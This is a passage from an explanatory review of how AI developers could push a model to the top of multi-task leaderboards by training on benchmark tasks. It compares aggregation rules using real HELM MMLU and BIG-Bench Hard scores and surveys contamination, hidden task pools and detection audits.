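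This comes closer than the Winogrande study to showing that common tuning can cancel a developer's preparation. But the second stage can fail if a model lacks the knowledge to produce useful answers, and a majority vote can reward a consistent mistake. Majority voting also suits questions with one short answer better than tasks like summarisation, where two good answers rarely match.

### Hiding or changing the tasks

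Organisers can also make it harder for a developer to know which tasks to train on. Suppose they have 50 tasks and draw five at random after the developer has submitted T, and training on any one of the five would be enough to put T first. If the five tasks were published in advance, the developer would need to train on only one. With the random draw, training on 10 of the 50 gives a 69% chance that at least one of them is drawn, and the developer would have to train on 22 to raise that chance to 95%.

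Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this kind of secrecy in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026). In their game, organisers want models to do well on every task that matters to society, but they know only some of those tasks. If they publish a fixed list, a developer has no reason to work on anything else. If they draw a task at random from a private pool, the developer does best by training for all the tasks it thinks might come up, including some the organisers may not have thought of.

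The result depends on what the developer believes, because a developer that guesses the pool is narrow will prepare narrowly. Each round of testing also reveals some tasks, so the developer's guesses improve. Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting harm that grows in proportion to n / (n + N), where n is the number of tasks drawn so far and N is the number that matter. If 400 tasks matter and eight are drawn each week, the limit reaches half its maximum after 50 weeks.

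Drawing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier. Halving the random error takes about four times as many tasks. Truong and colleagues recommend finding gaps in the pool and adding tasks to fill them. In a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, the harm kept growing over 200 rounds when the organisers never corrected their pool, but rose and then fell when they did. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind is not enough, because a developer can still train for that kind of question.

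One example shows why testing models on unseen tasks is useful. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 scored about four times the previous record on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, but only tied with two other models, K3 and Fable 5, on held-out puzzles of the same type. On one held-out puzzle, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, which suggests it was already familiar with that kind of puzzle. This doesn't prove that Anthropic deliberately trained for the benchmark.

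When a leaderboard keeps its tasks secret, outsiders cannot check them for wrong answers and have to trust that the organisers don't favour anyone. New tasks also take a lot of work to add. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

### Objections to tuning every model

Common tuning takes a lot of computing on a large leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues produced 1,464 tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark, and tried three learning rates for each. They left out models with more than 14 billion parameters because of the computing required. Gordienko and colleagues studied 4,507 models, and tuning each one on 24 BIG-Bench Hard tasks would take over 108,000 runs, even with only one learning rate.

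Zhang and colleagues reply that a leaderboard would need fewer benchmarks if the benchmarks agreed more. Using fewer would save money but also leave a developer with fewer tasks to train on. A cheaper partial substitute for tuning is to put five worked examples in the prompt, which raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.61.

Access is a bigger obstacle. Organisers can tune a model only if they have its weights or if its developer offers a tuning service, and some commercial developers do not make this easy. Zhang and colleagues blame those developers and hope that leaderboards like theirs will encourage them to open up. Until they do, organisers have to leave out some commercial models or test them under different conditions. Putting worked examples in the prompt requires neither the weights nor a tuning service.

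Tuning also changes what the leaderboard measures. A model that does badly at first but learns quickly can overtake one that works well immediately. Scores after tuning are useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model, but the ordinary scores are more useful to someone who plans to use it unchanged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may blur the difference between a model's general ability and its capacity to adapt during testing. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing both kinds of score. But if customers keep looking at the ordinary ranking, developers will still have a reason to manipulate it.

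### Why the aggregation rule still matters

Chen and colleagues' game allows for several kinds of ability but combines them into one score with fixed weights, and a developer chooses how much to train but not which tasks to train on. The game therefore cannot show whether a leaderboard that tunes its models should average their scores or count their wins.

Other work suggests that the aggregation rule affects what developers do. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) found that ordinary win rate can encourage developers to build similar models, while some weighted versions encourage them to specialise. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) proposes weighting test questions with developers' incentives in mind. It found that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to improve results on half of the questions, compared with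 only 14% for more pretraining. An equal-weight average could therefore push developers towards fine-tuning.

Raman and colleagues found that an equilibrium can exist when developers care about their win rate rather than their rank. In their model, a slightly better model wins slightly more often, so barely overtaking a rival increases a developer's reward only slightly. The equilibrium can disappear if the better model almost always wins. Mean win rate on a multi-task leaderboard is closer to that case, because the model with the higher score on a task gets the whole win, however small the margin.

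Common tuning could reverse which rule is harder to manipulate. Suppose it raises B, C and T to 0.75, 0.72 and 0.70 on task 1 of the five-task suite and leaves the other scores unchanged. Suppose also that further training can add at most 0.06 to T's score on any task. T is 0.26 behind A in total, so under the mean its developer has to train on all five tasks. Under mean win rate, training on tasks 2 to 5 is enough, because T then scores 0.82 on each and beats A by 12 Borda points to 11. The tuning raises k from 1 to 5 under the mean and leaves it at 4 under mean win rate.

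## How many tasks a developer must train on: MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard

In the invented suites, changing a few scores could change which rule was hardest to manipulate. Gordienko and colleagues then used real scores from two public leaderboards to calculate k for every model under all four rules. A typical model needed the most tasks under mean win rate on both leaderboards. The order of the other three rules differed between the two.

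### The two sets of scores

The first leaderboard, HELM MMLU, tests language models on all 57 MMLU subjects, each counted as one task. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, explain that they built it because developers' own MMLU scores were hard to compare. For example, Google had compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0%, obtained with an elaborate prompting method, with GPT-4's score under ordinary prompting. With ordinary prompting, Gemini Ultra got 83.7%. HELM gave every model the same five worked examples per subject and required a one-letter answer. Gordienko and colleagues used the first version of the leaderboard and kept the 22 models that had a score on every subject.

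The second set of scores covers 24 BIG-Bench Hard tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where 4,507 models had complete results. Many of these models are close variants of one another from the same account. Hugging Face put three worked examples in each prompt. The score is accuracy, adjusted for the length of the answer options.

Each model took a turn as the target, T, and its score on every trained task became 1.

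Gordienko and colleagues ranked the models on BIG-Bench Hard alone, but developers were competing on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks. If all six counted equally, even a gain of 1 on one of the 24 tasks would have added only 1/144, or about 0.007, to a model's overall average. So these values of k apply to a leaderboard with just the 24 tasks.

### What a typical model needs

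The table gives the middle value of k across all the target models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Rule | MMLU (57 tasks) | Share of MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | Share of BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 [13, 22] | 28% | 13 [13, 13] | 54% |
| Median | 23 [19, 28] | 40% | 12 [12, 12] | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 [28, 29] | 51% | 12 [12, 12] | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 [41, 50] | 78% | 22 [22, 22] | 92% |

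Each model's k is exact for a given score matrix. The intervals show how much the median k might change with a different selection of developers. Gordienko and colleagues resampled the developers with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the median each time from all the models of the developers drawn. The MMLU intervals are wide because its 22 models come from only a few developers.

This procedure keeps each model's k fixed, but every k depends on the same few leading models. A different leader could raise or lower most k values at once, and the intervals don't account for that.

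Gordienko and colleagues also compared the rules in pairs on the same target models. All the differences were statistically significant on both suites (p < 0.001 after correcting for the number of comparisons). With 4,507 models, many of them nearly identical, even small differences easily reach significance, so the sizes of the differences are more informative. Switching from the mean to mean win rate increases the number of tasks a developer must train on by a median of 25.5 per model on MMLU and 8 on BIG-Bench Hard.

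To check whether accounts with many uploads had distorted the results, they recalculated k using only the best model from each account (718 models). The median k fell from 22 to 21 under mean win rate and stayed the same under the other rules.

### Why two of the rules stop at half the tasks

Under pairwise majority, the median k is 29 on MMLU and 12 on BIG-Bench Hard. Both are the maximum the rule can require, half the tasks rounded up, so at least half of the models on each suite need that many. Their k would be the same even if their scores were much worse.

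The median has the same limit. On BIG-Bench Hard, at least half of the models reach it. On MMLU, the median is 23 because a typical model needs high enough scores on 29 subjects and already has them on six.

The mean has no such limit. It requires the fewest tasks on MMLU, but for a typical model on BIG-Bench Hard it requires one more than the median or pairwise majority. Because pairwise majority is ordinal, the results don't support a general claim that ordinal rules are harder to manipulate than cardinal ones.

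A developer must train on more tasks under mean win rate than under any of the other three rules. The gap from the next-highest rule is 15.5 tasks on MMLU and nine on BIG-Bench Hard. With thousands of models on the list, a typical model is far behind the leader on most tasks, and training on one task recovers little more than the places the model had lost on that task. If the leader came first on all 24 tasks, a model that was always in the middle of the list would have to train on all 24. The observed value of 22 is close to that.

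### Models that need only a few tasks

A developer is more likely to attempt manipulation when it requires training on only a few tasks. The next table shows the percentage of models that could reach first place by training on at most five or ten tasks, again with 95% intervals. The percentages include models that are already first.

| Rule | MMLU, up to 5 | MMLU, up to 10 | BIG-Bench Hard, up to 5 | BIG-Bench Hard, up to 10 |
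|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.6 [0, 31.6] | 31.8 [15.0, 45.8] | 0.98 [0.56, 1.50] | 19.3 [14.6, 24.5] |
| Median | 9.1 [0, 18.2] | 13.6 [0, 31.6] | 1.04 [0.57, 1.65] | 15.5 [11.5, 20.1] |
| Pairwise majority | 4.5 [0, 11.5] | 9.1 [0, 18.2] | 0.33 [0.12, 0.60] | 6.2 [4.0, 9.3] |
| Mean win rate | 4.5 [0, 11.5] | 9.1 [0, 18.2] | 0.49 [0.23, 0.81] | 3.4 [2.0, 5.3] |

On MMLU, 4.5% is one model out of 22, and it must be the leader, whose k is 0. So no other model could reach first place by training on five subjects under pairwise majority or mean win rate, while two others could under the mean. With ten subjects, six others could reach first place under the mean, two under the median, and one each under pairwise majority and mean win rate.

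On BIG-Bench Hard, pairwise majority lets through the fewest models at five tasks, with 15, compared with 22 under mean win rate, 44 under the mean and 47 under the median. The intervals for pairwise majority and mean win rate overlap, so a different set of developers could easily reverse their order. At ten tasks, mean win rate lets through 151 models and pairwise majority 278.

Mean win rate could be easier to manipulate than pairwise majority for a strong model that does very badly on one or two tasks. Suppose A is 10th on all 24 tasks, while T is 5th on six, 12th on sixteen and 2,000th on two. Under pairwise majority, A beats T by 18 tasks to 6, so T needs six more tasks to draw level. Under mean win rate, T is 3,982 Borda points behind A, nearly all from the two bad tasks. Training on each of them closes the gap by 2,000 points, so T can overtake A by training on both.

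Gordienko and colleagues counted how often mean win rate requires at least as many tasks as each other rule:

| Compared with | MMLU (22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models) | Exceptions on BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22 | 4,492 | 15 |
| Median | 22 | 4,490 | 17 |
| Pairwise majority | 21 | 4,473 | 34 |

The exceptions are rare, but some of them need few tasks to reach first place. Under mean win rate, 22 models need at most five tasks, compared with only 15 under pairwise majority. At least seven of the 34 exceptions in the last row therefore need at most five tasks under mean win rate but more than five under pairwise majority, which makes pairwise majority harder for their developers to manipulate.

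### Models near the top are easier to push into first place

The middle value of k is for a mediocre model, and few customers would believe it if such a model suddenly came first. Gordienko and colleagues therefore looked separately at the quarter of models with the highest mean scores.

| Target models | Mean | Median | Pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all 22 | 16 | 23 | 29 | 44.5 |
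| MMLU, top 6 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 18 | 21 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, all 4,507 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, top 1,127 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, one per account, top 180 of 718 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 13 |

The top models need fewer tasks under almost every rule. Mean win rate still gives the most protection, but on MMLU its lead over pairwise majority shrinks from 15.5 tasks to three. For these models, the mean requires the fewest tasks on BIG-Bench Hard too, so a leaderboard that averages scores would be the easiest for a developer with a strong model to manipulate.

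Mai and Liang's published scores show how quickly k can fall near the top of the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus led with 84.6%, and GPT-4 had 82.4%. If these figures are averages over the 57 subjects, with each subject scored from 0 to 1, GPT-4's total was 1.25 lower. Its developer would then have had to train on between two and eight subjects to reach the top when ranked by mean score. Gemini 1.0 Pro, near the middle of the list with 70.0%, needed between nine and 28, and Llama 2 7B, with 45.8%, needed between 23 and 41.

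Small differences in testing also matter more near the top. The developers reported 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus and 86.4% for GPT-4. With those scores, GPT-4 would have been 0.23 behind in total, and training on at most two subjects would have been enough to overtake Claude 3 Opus. HELM's scores are a better basis for comparison because developers tested their models in different ways. But a change in prompting can evidently affect k as much as a change of aggregation rule.

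Model size shows the same pattern on BIG-Bench Hard. Larger models tend to score higher, and they need fewer tasks.

| Parameters | Models | Mean | Median | Pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 billion | 774 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 23 |
| 3 to 8 billion | 1,186 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| 8 to 15 billion | 2,108 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| 15 to 40 billion | 243 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 19 |
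| Over 40 billion | 196 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 14 |

A developer who can choose the model's size might therefore start with a large one. This doesn't necessarily make manipulation cheaper, because each training example takes more computing on a larger model. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on eight tasks would probably cost more than training one with 3 billion on sixteen.

### Allowing for how much each model can improve

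A weak model has a large deficit to make up, but it also has more room to improve. To separate these effects, Gordienko and colleagues divided each k by a reference number that reflects how much the model can usefully improve under that rule. They call the result normalised robustness.

For the mean, the reference number is the upper limit on k from the section on averaging scores. This is the number of tasks T would need if it had the same room for improvement on every task. The limit for Gemini 1.0 Pro was 28, so if its actual k were 16, its normalised robustness would be 16/28, or 0.57.

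The reference number for mean win rate is similarly the number of tasks that T would need to catch its strongest rival if every task closed the gap by the same amount. For the median, it is the number of tasks on which training could lift T over the required score. For pairwise majority, it is the number of tasks on which T loses to at least one rival that beats it by majority.

| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
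|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Median | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise majority | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Mean win rate | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The mean now comes second on both suites. Its k is low on MMLU partly because models have a lot of room to improve on a few subjects. The developer of a typical model needs to train on only 57% as many subjects as if that room were evenly spread. On BIG-Bench Hard the room is spread more evenly, so choosing the tasks with the most room reduces the number needed by less.

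These figures help explain why k is low or high, but they are a poor guide to which rule is safest. Each rule has its own reference number, so 0.57 under the mean and 0.51 under pairwise majority are fractions of different numbers. A developer's effort depends on the actual number of tasks, which on MMLU is 16 under the mean and 29 under pairwise majority.

Better models also have lower normalised robustness under every rule. On MMLU, the rank correlation between a model's mean score and its normalised robustness is −0.98 for the mean, the median and mean win rate, and −0.89 for pairwise majority. On BIG-Bench Hard, with one model per account, it ranges from −0.65 to −0.94. The strongest models therefore need both fewer tasks and a smaller share of the improvement available to them.

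### Counting test questions instead of tasks

The number of questions varies greatly between MMLU subjects, so a developer who obtains leaked questions might care more about how many it needs than how many subjects they come from. Gordienko and colleagues repeated the calculation, measuring each task by its number of test questions. For BIG-Bench Hard, they used one model per account.

| Rule | MMLU questions | Share of 14,042 | BIG-Bench Hard questions | Share of 5,761 |
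|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,307 | 16% | 3,011 | 52% |
| Median | 2,652.5 | 19% | 2,761 | 48% |
| Pairwise majority | 3,592 | 26% | 2,761 | 48% |
| Mean win rate | 8,446 | 60% | 5,011 | 87% |

On MMLU, all the shares are much lower than before because the developer can choose small subjects. Pairwise majority typically requires training on half of the subjects but only about a quarter of the questions. Mean win rate still requires training on 60% of the questions, since a developer who has to cover most of the subjects can't avoid all the large ones. BIG-Bench Hard tasks have between 146 and 250 questions each, so the choice of tasks makes little difference.

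The number of test questions is only a rough guide to how much effort training on a task takes. A developer who trains on similar questions instead of leaked ones can use any number of them, and some subjects may be much harder to learn than others. Gordienko and colleagues note that other assumptions about effort could change the comparison between the rules.

### What these results can show about leaderboards in 2026

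Both sets of scores are old. According to Stanford CRFM's *Releases*, HELM MMLU did not include Llama 3 or Mixtral 8x22B until its second version, so neither is among the 22 models. Burtenshaw of Hugging Face announced the Open LLM Leaderboard's retirement in March 2025, and Hugging Face now lists it as archived. Developers no longer have much to gain from a high rank on either leaderboard.

The scores may also already reflect some manipulation. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* says it chose its benchmarks partly because models at the time were generally free of contamination. But that was in 2024, and many developers submitted models after learning which benchmarks the leaderboard used. If the leader's developer had trained it on some of the tasks, an honest rival's k would measure how much the rival must do to catch up with a manipulated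 score.

The formulas and the limit of half the tasks apply to any score matrix that meets the assumptions, however old it is. The pattern near the top probably carries over, since a model with a small deficit needs less improvement. But the percentages depend on the particular models and tasks, so a developer would not necessarily have to train on 78% of another suite that uses mean win rate.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these measurements on a current leaderboard. Many current leaderboards are also built differently. For example, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines only nine evaluations and weights them unequally, so a developer using the mean formula would have to multiply each possible gain by its weight before sorting.

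Mistral Large 4, for example, had a total score of 26.0 out of 100 in November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *aa intelligence index*, gives its category scores as 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Each of these categories makes up a quarter of the index and consists of two evaluations. If training on these four of the index's nine evaluations earned the model full marks on them, it would gain about 20 points from coding and 22 from science, raising its total to about 68. Raschka warns that the category scores may not match the official total exactly, but the average of this model's four category scores is 26.05.

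A model close to the top would need far less. In July 2026, the best models from six companies scored 60, 59, 57, 54, 51 and 51 on an earlier version of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With the current weights, a model nine points behind the leader could catch up by raising its score by 0.60 on one evaluation weighted at 15%.

When models are this close, chance also affects the order. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how uncertain the rankings are on several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. It puts 13 models in the leading tier under its narrowest setting and 29 under its widest. Gordienko and colleagues calculate k as if every score were exact, so a model in that tier might have a k of 1 on one sample of test questions and 0 on another.

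The rules also can't differ as much in how many parts a developer must train on when an index has only nine. If the parts had equal weight, the median and pairwise majority would never require training on more than five, and mean win rate would require at most nine. AutomationBench-AA may be harder to train on than the other parts because Artificial Analysis keeps its 657 tasks private.

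## When training raises a score only partly, or raises other scores too

Gordienko and colleagues found that mean win rate was the hardest rule to manipulate, but they assumed that training on a task earns a perfect score on it and doesn't change any other score. Real training often raises the score by less. Smaller gains can make the mean impossible to manipulate while leaving mean win rate as easy to manipulate as before, so the comparison may not hold.

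### How much training raises a score

Training a model on questions similar to a benchmark's usually leaves its score well short of full marks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) took models trained before November 2023 and fine-tuned them on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, which raised their MMLU scores by an average of 0.086. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fine-tuning on about 600,000 practice examples raised scores by 0.223. Newer models gained much less, probably because their developers had already trained them on similar material.

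Leaked test questions can have a much larger effect. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained four small models on benchmark data, starting with MMLU's training set and ending with the test questions of every benchmark they used. The table shows some results for the largest model, LLaMA-2 7B.

| Benchmark | Before | MMLU training set | All training sets | Training and test sets |
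|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.430 | 0.516 | 0.522 | 0.963 |
| C3 (Chinese reading comprehension) | 0.377 | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.986 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.553 | 0.495 | 0.611 | 0.995 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.239 | 0.376 |

When the test questions have leaked, full marks is a fair approximation of this model's score on multiple-choice tasks. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, it got little more than a third of the questions right even after training on them. The two smallest models, with 1.3 billion parameters each, gained less. GPT-Neo reached only 0.52 on MMLU after training on the test set, and phi-1.5's GSM8K score fell from 0.285 to 0.228.

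The gain also depends on how often a model sees the questions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained very small models from scratch on text that included up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Ten copies or fewer made almost no difference to the score, but about 100 copies raised it close to the maximum. So the effort needed to train on a task can depend heavily on the size of the gain, whereas Gordienko and colleagues treat it as fixed.

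Organisers can remove some of these gains by changing how they run the test. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, models trained on the test set did no better than models that had never been trained on it. Making the models choose their words more randomly also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

Rewording the questions doesn't always remove the gain, though. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an invented fact that a model could learn only in training. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the facts for half the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest. Seeing the fact raised accuracy by 0.032 to 0.107, and by almost as much when Singh reworded the task. The reworded tasks still depended on the same facts,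 whereas the models in the MATH experiment had memorised whole solutions.

The gains in Singh's experiment also varied between models. Gemma 4 31B gained more than Mistral 7B on database tasks (0.107 against 0.032) but less on Python tasks (0.043 against 0.072). A developer therefore can't assume that the tasks with the most room for improvement will improve the most. The sizes of the gains also depend partly on Singh's choice to apply the extra training at less than half strength.

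In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) analysed 74 versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on benchmark data, mostly leaked test questions. They measured how much better each model did on the original questions than on paraphrases, compared with a clean model. For models trained on the original test set, the difference averaged 0.187, with a standard deviation of 0.146. After a single pass through the test set, it averaged 0.062.

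### What smaller gains do to each rule

When a leaderboard averages scores, a developer whose training brings smaller gains has to train on more tasks. GPT-4 was 1.25 behind Claude 3 Opus in total on HELM MMLU. If training had brought full marks, its developer would have needed at most eight subjects to catch up. With a gain of 0.187 per subject it would have needed at least seven, and with 0.086 at least 15. Gemini 1.0 Pro was 8.3 behind. Its developer would have needed at least 45 subjects at 0.187 each, and at 0.086 it couldn't have caught up even by training on all 57. The two gains per subject come from older and mostly weaker models, so the calculation is only illustrative.

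A limit on how much training can raise each score may not affect rules that count wins. Suppose training can add at most 0.10 to any of T's scores in the five-task suite. T's total is 0.86 behind A's and can rise by at most 0.50, so k becomes infinite under the mean. But T is only 0.04 behind A on each of tasks 2 to 5, so a gain of 0.10 still puts it first on those tasks. So k remains 4 under mean win rate, and 3 under pairwise majority and the median.

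The mean can also be the easier rule to manipulate when gains are small. Suppose T scores 0.95 on two tasks and 0.60 on three, and its only rival scores 0.75 on all five. T's total is 0.05 lower, so gaining 0.10 on one weak task puts it ahead under the mean. But even if T gained 0.10 on all three weak tasks, it would still lose each of them and so would not win a majority of tasks.

The formulas for the mean, the median and mean win rate still work when training raises a score to less than full marks, but the formula for pairwise majority doesn't, because it assumes that T comes first on every task it trains on.

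### A budget in score points

If large gains are hard to achieve, the total number of score points a developer has to add may matter more than the number of tasks. Gordienko and colleagues suggest that future work include a limit on this total, which can change which rule looks safest from manipulation.

Suppose a rival scores 0.80 on each of five tasks and T scores 0.79 on each. To draw level on the mean, T has to gain 0.05 in total. To win a majority of the tasks, it has to gain just over 0.03, spread evenly over three of them. If the gaps differed, T would only have to overtake the rival on the three tasks where it was closest.

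The difference is much larger in the original five-task suite:

| Rule | Tasks needed, with full marks | Score points needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.86 |
| Median | 3 | 0.12 |
| Pairwise majority | 3 | 0.12 |
| Mean win rate | 4 | just over 0.16 |

The mean requires the fewest tasks but over five times as many points as mean win rate. This order can also differ. In the example where T scores 0.95 on two tasks and 0.60 on three, T needs 0.05 points under the mean but just over 0.15 to win a third task.

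Under the mean, the developer doesn't have to search for the plan that adds the fewest points, because a point counts the same on every task. Under the Borda count, the problem becomes a form of shift bribery in which the number of points needed depends on how far T moves. Moving T past a rival on a task requires raising its score by the gap between them, and Elkind and colleagues' approximation method still works.

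Score points measure effort imperfectly. Raising a score from 0.30 to 0.35 may take a few hours of training, while raising it from 0.94 to 0.99 may be impossible without access to the test questions. A realistic budget would need a separate curve for each task, showing how much effort each gain in score takes.

Mean win rate can require fewer tasks than the mean even if training does bring full marks:

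| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.56 |
| Rival | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.48 |

T already wins task 1, so training on either of the other tasks gives it a majority of wins. Under the mean, T has to gain 0.92 in total. The largest possible gain on one task is 0.90, so T has to train on two. It can't build a useful lead on task 3 because the rival's score there is already close to the maximum. Such cases were rare on BIG-Bench Hard.

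### Crowded tasks make places cheap

The smallest MMLU subjects have 100 questions. Suppose twenty rivals score between 0.91 and 0.95 on one of them, and T scores 0.90. Six more correct answers would put T ahead of all twenty and earn it 20 Borda points, but would raise its mean over 57 subjects by only about 0.001. This sensitivity to small changes was one reason HELM's organisers switched to the mean.

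Scores on a task tend to crowd together as models master it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the useful information in an old benchmark comes from a small number of hard questions. Easy questions no longer separate the models and are more likely to have leaked. A developer who obtains only the hard questions could therefore gain many places on such a task.

On a crowded leaderboard, chance alone can move a model several places. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) secretly entered the same model twice on Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

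Xiao and Cheng's results are more reassuring about leaderboards as a whole. They ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, first with the original questions and then with paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when half the models gained about 0.16 on half the questions.

This is good evidence that accidental leaks affect most models to a similar extent, at least in this sample of mostly older models. It is less relevant to deliberate manipulation, because a developer needs to raise only one model's rank. Xiao and Cheng added deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K ranking, and one of these models fell 17 places when they switched to paraphrased questions.

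### One training set can raise many scores

A developer may not need separate training for each task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also studied HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. Researchers usually score these benchmarks by checking which answer a model gives the highest probability, without showing it the options. Scored this way, newer models did no better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. In MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models led by 0.120 on ARC and 0.114 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning every model on MMLU's training data nearly eliminated both gaps.

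The models had evidently learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, which helps on any task in that format, including all 57 MMLU subjects. If one training set adds 0.086 to every subject's score, the gains add up to 4.9 points, almost four times GPT-4's deficit. A strong model like GPT-4 would probably gain less, but counting each subject as a separate job still clearly overstates the developer's work.

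A developer can also choose pretraining data to raise scores on several benchmarks at once. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested a method that finds web documents similar to the training examples of chosen benchmarks. Across more than 500 models, those trained on the selected documents beat a strong baseline on nine of ten target benchmarks and needed about half the computing to match it, though their broader abilities suffered somewhat. When the researchers targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still matched or beat the baseline on the original ten. Much of this is ordinary improvement in training data, so it would be odd to call all of it manipulation.

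Specialised training can also lower other scores. When Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 on the MMLU training set, its scores rose on seven of the other 15 benchmarks and fell on eight. Its mean over all 16 benchmarks, including MMLU, rose by about 0.008 because of a huge gain on C3. Excluding C3, the mean would have fallen by about 0.018. A majority vote between the original and trained models would have tied, eight tasks to eight.

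The damage was worse on tasks unrelated to the training data. After training on all the training sets, LLaMA-2 fell from 0.268 to 0.085 on the coding benchmark HumanEval and lost almost all its ability to summarise news articles. But Zhou and colleagues trained on benchmark data alone, which a sensible developer would avoid. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a gentler approach, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the fine-tuning data for a 7-billion-parameter model. On prompts from the Arena, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its MMLU score was 0.665 with no Arena data, 0.644 with 30% and 0.659 with 70%.

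Even a small loss can lower a model's mean win rate, because it can drop the model several places on a task where many models have similar scores. Gains shared across tasks can matter more. Suppose tasks 2 to 5 of the five-task suite are so similar that one training set adds 0.05 to T's score on each of them. T then beats A on all four and comes first by mean win rate. k is still 4, but the developer needed only one training set, the same number as under the mean.

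### Giving similar tasks less weight

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose that similar tasks should share their weight. The organisers first decide how to measure the distance between tasks. A formula then assigns the weights, which add up to 1 and meet these conditions:

- Every task has some weight.
- Tasks in symmetrical positions have equal weight, and very close tasks have almost equal weight.
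- A small change to the tasks changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy of a task has almost no effect on the weights of distant tasks.

Requiring a group of near-copies to always have the same total weight as a single task would be simpler, but Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this can treat near-copies unequally. Suppose one task stands alone and three others are close together, so the group gets half the weight. If the three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. Even if all three are almost identical, a tiny change in one of them could alter the weights a lot. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore adopt the weaker conditions above, and prove that weights meeting them exist when the distances are ordinary geometric ones.

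Suppose task 1 in the five-task suite gets a weight of 1/2 and the four similar tasks get 1/8 each. Under mean win rate, the training set for tasks 2 to 5 then closes only two thirds of the gap between T and A, so the developer now has to train on task 1 as well.

Under the mean, these weights make manipulation easier. T would need to gain only 0.74 on task 1 to catch A, compared with 0.86 when all tasks have equal weight. Sharing weight among similar tasks gives an unusual task more influence on the score, which is a problem if that task is easy to train on.

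Berriaud and Wattenhofer let the organisers choose the distance between tasks. To discourage manipulation, that distance should reflect how much training on one task raises the score on another. Subject matter may be a poor guide to this, since practice with MMLU's format also raised scores on science and common-sense questions.

### Whether training on more tasks is easier to detect

A high k is supposed to deter developers partly because each extra task increases the risk of detection. This is plausible when a developer uses leaked test questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, studied audits that look for differences in how a model behaves on questions it has and hasn't seen. They estimate that an audit with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about

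(2.49 / (α × e))²

questions to have an 80% chance of detecting contamination. Here α is the share of questions the model has seen, and e is the average difference in the detector's readings between seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations.

A typical developer on MMLU would have to train on 16% of the test questions under the mean and 60% under mean win rate. If e is 0.2, an audit would need about 5,700 questions to detect the manipulation under the mean, but only about 430 under mean win rate. These figures are rough, because the formula was unreliable for small audits in all nine cases that Shihab and colleagues checked.

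Existing audits are often wrong. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit results were correct. They also warn that an audit that finds nothing may have been too weak.

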